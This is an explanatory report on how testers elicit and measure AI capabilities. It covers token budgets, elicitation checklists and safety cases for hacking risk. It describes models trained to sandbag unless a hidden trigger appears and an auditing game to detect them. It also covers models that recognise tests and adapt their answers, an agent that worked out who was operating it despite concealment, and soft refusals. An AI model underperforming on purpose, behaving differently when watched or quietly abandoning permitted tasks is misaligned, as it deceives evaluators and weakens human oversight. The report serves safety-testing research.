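One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on some tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger, so that the organisers could prove the models still had the ability. The other three were normal, though two had harmless quirks such as switching languages. A second team had to work out which models had been trained to do badly, and on which tests. One of the tests was a set of capture-the-flag tasks for agents.

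At first, the second team could read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but not train the models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 160 person-hours, the team had judged only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three normal models was sandbagging, and the only model it recommended for release was one of the sandbaggers. After getting permission to train the models and spending another 80 person-hours, the team judged two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would do at least that well about 80% of the time.

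The table includes results from further analysis after the game.

| Type of check | Access needed | Did it reveal hidden ability? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and changing prompts | Ordinary use of the model | Not reliably | Frequent |
| Examining internal activity | The model's internal data | It gave useful signs for one of the two sandbaggers | Harmless quirks could trigger them |
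| Training on a correct answer from the same test | Permission to train the model | It restored full performance in both sandbaggers | Some normal models improved too |

A single correct answer was enough for the training to work. Training on different tasks was less useful because it failed on the model that held back only in the hacking test. The second team ran out of time before it could train that model on a hacking task, which the later analysis showed would have produced a large improvement.

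The false alarms matter less to a tester who only wants to measure capability. If a normal model improves after seeing one correct answer, its original score was too low for some reason other than deliberate underperformance, and the new score may be a better estimate of its capability. Taylor and Bloom, in a commentary on the exercise, argue that removing underperformance by training before a test may be easier than detecting it reliably. They still want better detection, because evidence of deliberate underperformance would be a warning about the model's other behaviour.

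Outside testers often can't train the models they receive, and open-ended tasks may have no correct answer to use as a training example.

The exercise involved one team of detectives and two sandbagging models built from the same original, so it gives no reliable estimate of how often each method works. The models may also be unrealistic, because they had learned to underperform without reasoning about it. A model that chose to sandbag might write down its plan and be easier to catch, but it might also resist training that worked on these two.

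### Looking for sandbagging in real tests

UK AISI had also looked for spontaneous sandbagging, which nobody had trained or told the model to do. It used an automated monitor to check over 2,700 transcripts from its past tests, and in December 2025 it reported that no model had written about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. In an earlier update on this work, UK AISI mentioned soft refusals, in which a model stops engaging with a task without openly declining it.

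If the monitor catches every case of sandbagging and the transcripts were a random sample, finding none in 2,700 would put the true rate probably below about 0.1% (3/2,700). If it catches only one case in ten, that limit rises to about 1%. The monitor's detection rate is unknown. It could read only what the models wrote, and reading transcripts was one of the least successful methods in the auditing game. UK AISI acknowledged that models might be sandbagging in ways its monitors couldn't detect.

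The institute had also warned that models might solve harder problems while writing down fewer of their steps. A year later, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. If the same monitor finds no problem, that may therefore be weaker evidence about a model from late 2026 than about one from 2025.

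### Models that recognise a test

Newer models are also better at detecting tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often do this. A model that detects a test may give the answers testers expect instead of behaving as it would in ordinary use.

Sometimes the set-up reveals that a task is a test. Dubois and colleagues mention a benchmark of harmful tasks in which error messages showed a folder named "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. An agent that can explore its surroundings may learn much more. In April 2026, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, staff placed an agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked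 out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Recognising a test lowers a model's capability score only if the model also has a reason to do badly. A capture-the-flag task is obviously an exercise, and a model that recognises this may be less likely to mistake it for a real attack and refuse it.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that models deliberately underperformed more often when given prompts designed to make them more aware of being tested. In programming tasks, however, models wrote that they intended to do badly and then produced correct code anyway. This is mildly reassuring for tests that depend on working programs, but the experiment doesn't show how often models underperform without such prompts. The paper recommends testing models under a range of prompts instead of one fixed set-up. If a model's score drops sharply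 only when the prompt makes the test obvious, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

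## How did testers decide that they had tried hard enough?

After fixing the faults they found in the transcripts, testers still have to decide when to stop improving the agent. UK AISI and its partners have published rules for running elicitation experiments well, and AISI has proposed ways to check whether extra tokens still help. Neither establishes how much work on prompts and scaffolds is enough, so the decision depends a lot on deadlines and the testers' judgement.

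### The written rules

In 2025, a UK AISI team spent two months standardising how the institute's researchers run elicitation experiments, and produced a checklist. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testing organisations. The guide formally excludes tests of agents, but many of its practices apply to them too. The table compares the guide with UK AISI's summary of its checklist.

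| | UK AISI's checklist | International network's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Choose an appropriate one | Consider comparing with people or other AI systems |
| Pilot | Run a pilot study | Try 2–5 tasks by hand, then small runs before the full one |
| Separate tasks | Avoid leaks between tuning and testing | Use three sets with no tasks in common |
| Record of changes | Use shared documentation and consistent formats | Write down each change, the reason for it and its effect |
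| Failed attempts | Report negative results as well as positive ones | Record the settings tried and discarded |
| When to stop | Exhaust the prompt techniques that could help | No rule |

The closest thing to a stopping rule in either document is trying every prompt technique, but testers can only try the ones they know. UK AISI names only one technique, chain-of-thought reasoning, and prompts of that kind didn't help either hacking agent in the joint testing exercise. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

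The network defines elicitation as bringing out a capability to the level relevant to the question, which is not always the maximum. In its guide, it recommends that testers compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is meant to catch models that a provider serves in a degraded form, but it is also a practical check on effort, because a much higher score from the developer could mean that the developer used a better set-up.

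According to the guide, testers should use 70–80% of their tasks for tuning and keep 20–30% for the final score. This protects against overfitting but makes the final score less precise. UK AISI's transcript study had 71 tasks, and a quarter of those is about 18. A success rate near 50% on 18 tasks has a standard error of up to 12 points (0.5/√18), compared with 6 points on all 71. A ten-point gain, like the one UK AISI got from two weeks of tuning, could be hard to distinguish from chance on so few tasks. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of tasks could keep far more of them for the final score.

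The American guidance is still a draft. In January 2026, CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing models and agents on automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. The network's guide still cited this first draft in July. CAISI calls elicitation "performance optimization". *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes it as one of four principles for designing a test, along with comparability, realistic conditions and cost control. Optimisation can conflict with cost control and with comparability, as in the dispute over shared and tailored agents.

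The draft also covers the number of attempts at each task, the documentation of settings, and sensitivity analyses, which measure how much a score changes with the set-up. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to also recommend systematic rewording of requests, since agents often fail when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. If rewording changes a score a lot, the tester has probably not found the best prompt yet. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, from another respondent, the draft includes stopping conditions for open-ended agent tasks. Those conditions apply to a single attempt, not to the tester's search for a better agent.

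Under UK AISI's tiered testing plan in 2024, a large jump in a model's abilities would justify several weeks of work instead of the usual week or two, including full testing by experts in the field. Each tier had an expected length, so testing could end while the testers still had ideas to try.

### Is the score still rising?

Testers can check a token budget more objectively than a prompt, because they can plot the score against the tokens used. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound, as AISI wrote in July 2026. McFadyen and colleagues measured the rise at the end of each curve with this formula:

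growth at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y(cap) is the score with the full budget and y(cap/2) is the score with half of it. Dividing by log₁₀(2), or 0.301, converts the gain from the last doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if it is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. It has succeeded in 142 of the 355 attempts (40.0%) by 25 million tokens and in 149 (42.0%) by 50 million. Doubling the tokens therefore adds 1.97 percentage points. Dividing that by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives 6.6 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the score is still rising.

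| Benchmark | Token limit | Models still rising at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 50 million | All ten |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | All six |
| The Last Ones | 100 million | Three of five |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | Most of the four newer models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2; Opus 4.5 only without feedback, Opus 4.6 only with it |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 5 million | Opus 4.6; Opus 4 only with feedback |
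| HealthBench | 10 million | None of six |

A model needs very few late successes to count as still rising. On the hacking tasks, one success in the last doubling gives a growth rate of 0.94, just under the threshold, and two give 1.87. On FrontierMath's 12 problems, a single late success gives 5.5. This bias toward counting a model as still rising is sensible for a safety test, and it makes a flat result more informative than a rising one.

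The convention is least useful when growth is close to the cutoff, as it was on SWE-Bench Pro. Between 16 million and 30 million tokens, the six models gained an average of 0.27 points there, which is 0.99 points per tenfold increase in tokens (0.27 / log₁₀(30/16)). The results of one or two attempts could therefore decide whether a model's growth counted as flat. That may be why feedback seemed to have opposite effects on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On TerminalBench, the same calculation gives about 9 points, so the conclusion that 10 million tokens were too few is much safer.

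Even a clearly flat stretch may not last, because the formula uses only the last doubling, and a gap in the mix of tasks can flatten the curve for a while.

AISI is also working to define "minimum informative budgets", to distinguish a model that lacks ability from one that ran out of tokens. This involves checking whether the number of tasks the model solves at least twice has stopped growing as the token budget increases. If a model solves 40 tasks at least twice with 10 million tokens, 46 with 25 million and still 46 with 50 million, then 25 million is enough for that model on those tasks.

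However, the tester learns this only after running the model with 50 million tokens, and the next model may need more. AISI is therefore developing ways to forecast the results of large runs from smaller ones. Reach also leaves out rare successes. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will solve the task at least twice in five attempts only 26% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying would still benefit from that ability.

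### The cheapest success

Irregular, AISI's partner in the March 2026 study of token budgets, proposed a different measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is very small, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem. AISI and Irregular both found this dip on their difficult tasks, and AISI suggested that testers could use it to choose a budget without overspending.

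The dip can come long before the model's best performance. For example, AISI's hypothetical model from the same study solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, and its success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget. Suppose tokens cost $0.20 per million, roughly AISI's average, and every attempt uses its full budget.

| Token budget | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
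|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3% | $0.30 | $11 |
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 3 million | 8% | $0.60 | $7 |
| 8 million | 16% | $1.60 | $10 |
| 14 million | 20% | $2.80 | $14 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10.00 | $33 |

The model uses the fewest tokens per success at a budget of about 3 million tokens, where it solves only 8% of tasks. The number of tokens per success is proportional to B/p(B), where B is the budget and p(B) is the success rate. On a logarithmic curve, this ratio is lowest where the success rate equals the gain from multiplying the budget by e, or about 2.72. For this model, that gain is 25/ln(25), or 7.8 points. A tester who stopped at 3 million tokens would report a score far below the 20% risk threshold in the earlier example, which this model crosses at 14 million tokens.

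The cost per success still helps estimate whether an attack would be profitable. A criminal with thousands of possible targets would make cheap attempts and move on after each failure. Someone who needed to break into one particular network would spend more on each attempt, because some tasks are impossible on a small budget however often the agent tries.

### Enough to match whom?

Whether testers have tried hard enough also depends on the attacker they have in mind. According to UK AISI, attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their computing power, and their knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. This is another reason for the wide range of budgets that McFadyen and colleagues recommend, since scores at small budgets are relevant to attackers with few resources and scores at large budgets to those with many.

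The most direct way to test what a model adds to a novice's abilities is to compare novices who use it with a group that doesn't have it. Researchers call the difference uplift. The renamed American centre is writing guidance on this kind of study, and the first draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 2027. Testing with an elaborate scaffold could overestimate what a novice would achieve, at least until someone publishes the scaffold in a form anyone can use.

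A skilled criminal group could build its own agent and pay for many long attempts. A full run on The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 100 runs would cost $8,500. To match such a group, testers would need an agent at least as good as the best public ones, and a budget large enough that spending more would not raise the score or an attack would no longer be profitable. A few specialists working for two weeks may match a small group's effort, but a larger group could keep improving its agent for months.

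UK AISI rates the difficulty of hacking tasks on a scale of human skill with four levels: technical non-experts, apprentices (one to three years of professional experience), practitioners (three to ten years) and experts (more than ten years). It places opportunistic criminals among the apprentices and ransomware developers among the practitioners. But the scale doesn't specify how much money an attacker at each level would have or how much effort they would put into elicitation, which a tester would need to know to decide when to stop.

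Matching the effort of a well-funded state is much harder. A state could afford the tailored scaffolds and maximum computing power that UK AISI's tests often lack. It could also fine-tune any open-weight model, or a closed one if it stole the weights or the developer offered fine-tuning as a service. UK AISI often lacks the access it needs to fine-tune models. Its results are therefore weakest as evidence about what the strongest attackers could do.

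A test set-up that is good enough today may not be in a year. As tokens become cheaper, less well-funded attackers can afford token budgets that only rich ones could before. In 2024, UK AISI proposed retesting models after major changes, such as a longer context window, a new tool, or a new agent framework released by a third party.

### Does a failed search show a limit?

Testers may not have reached a model's limit even if they have followed all the rules, raised the budget until the score levelled off and found no prompt that improves it. The results for Opus 4 on HLE illustrate this. Without feedback, its score levelled off before it had used 5 million tokens. When the scaffold gave it feedback on which answers were wrong, its score was still rising at 5 million. The model and the questions were the same, so the plateau came from the lack of feedback.

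McFadyen and colleagues warn that any flat curve in their study could have a similar cause. They used a single scaffold and didn't try more elaborate methods, such as exploring several approaches in parallel or using a separate checker to guide the search. They therefore describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

Failing to find a better set-up is evidence that none exists, and the evidence is stronger if the testers were likely to find one that did exist. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a better set-up exists, and that each new idea would have a 20% chance of finding it. After ten independent ideas have failed, the chance that one exists falls to about 10%. If each idea had only a 5% chance of finding it, the figure falls only to 37%. But ideas from one team are rarely independent, because the same people tend to overlook the same things.

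Testers could estimate how likely they were to find a hidden ability by practising on models known to have one. In the sandbagging exercise, the organisers knew what two of the models could do, but prompting and reading transcripts did not reliably reveal it. That is a reason to give little weight to a search that used only those methods and found nothing, at least when a model might be sandbagging.

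### Safety margins and forecasts

Testers can allow for this uncertainty by acting before the score reaches the danger threshold. If the threshold is 50% and they believe that better elicitation could add 15 points, they can raise the alarm at 35%. This margin makes the uncertainty explicit, but testers have to choose its size. They can base it on earlier gains, though these vary with the model, the tasks and the starting set-up. A 15-point margin would cover UK AISI's gain from two weeks of tuning, but not the 25 points that AISI's hypothetical model gains from a larger token budget. A very large margin is safer, but testers would then raise the alarm about many harmless models.

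Forecasts could help to set the margin. UK AISI's work on predicting results at large budgets covers one source of later gains. Improvements in scaffolds are harder to predict, because they depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. UK AISI also sees elicitation experiments as a possible forecasting tool, and one that may need few resources, because what a model can do today with a lot of help may indicate what future models will be able to do.

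### How to argue that a model lacks a capability

A developer can also set out the whole argument so that others can attack its weak points. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how to do this for hacking. The authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and from UK AISI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Theirs is an inability argument, which means that the model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. It has five steps:

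1. State the overall claim, that the model poses no unacceptable hacking risk.
2. Describe the easiest ways it could cause harm, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. For example, the model might help a technical non-expert attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
3. Choose test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag tasks, and justify the choice with expert opinion or experiments.
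4. Choose the kinds of evaluation, which can be automated tests, automated tests with human oversight, or studies of people using the model.
5. Show that the model does not raise the attacker to the next level of skill.

The reason for starting with the easiest attacks is that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer then infers from the model's failure on the tests that it lacks the skill. This inference depends on a separate claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world, which the template requires the developer to state explicitly. The developer must also give evidence that the evaluation followed best practice, which could include a completed elicitation checklist or a flat curve of scores against tokens.

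The template also has a place for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false. For elicitation, one defeater might be that another team could build a much better scaffold. The developer would have to answer it with evidence, such as results from several scaffolds or from an independent team.

This is clearly better than reporting a low score and leaving readers to assume that the testers tried hard. But evidence of best practice shows mainly that the testers worked carefully, not how close they came to the model's limit. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template does not guarantee safety and that some of its claims could be false. They use a qualitative risk threshold because they think nobody can yet reliably link test scores to a numerical level of risk.

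In case the safety case proves wrong, the template by Goemans and colleagues requires the developer to monitor how people use the model, watch for new kinds of attack, and have a written procedure for revising the case. Other industries maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Revision is of limited use for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the model once it is released. Goemans and colleagues write that the safety case for such a model may need more foresight, so the developer would have to consider future scaffolds before release.

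Since 2024, it has also become harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. UK AISI reported that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. If a model can already do the harmful thing, the argument fails no matter how much more elicitation testers do. The developer must instead argue that safeguards will stop people from misusing the model, or that the model will reliably behave well despite having the ability.
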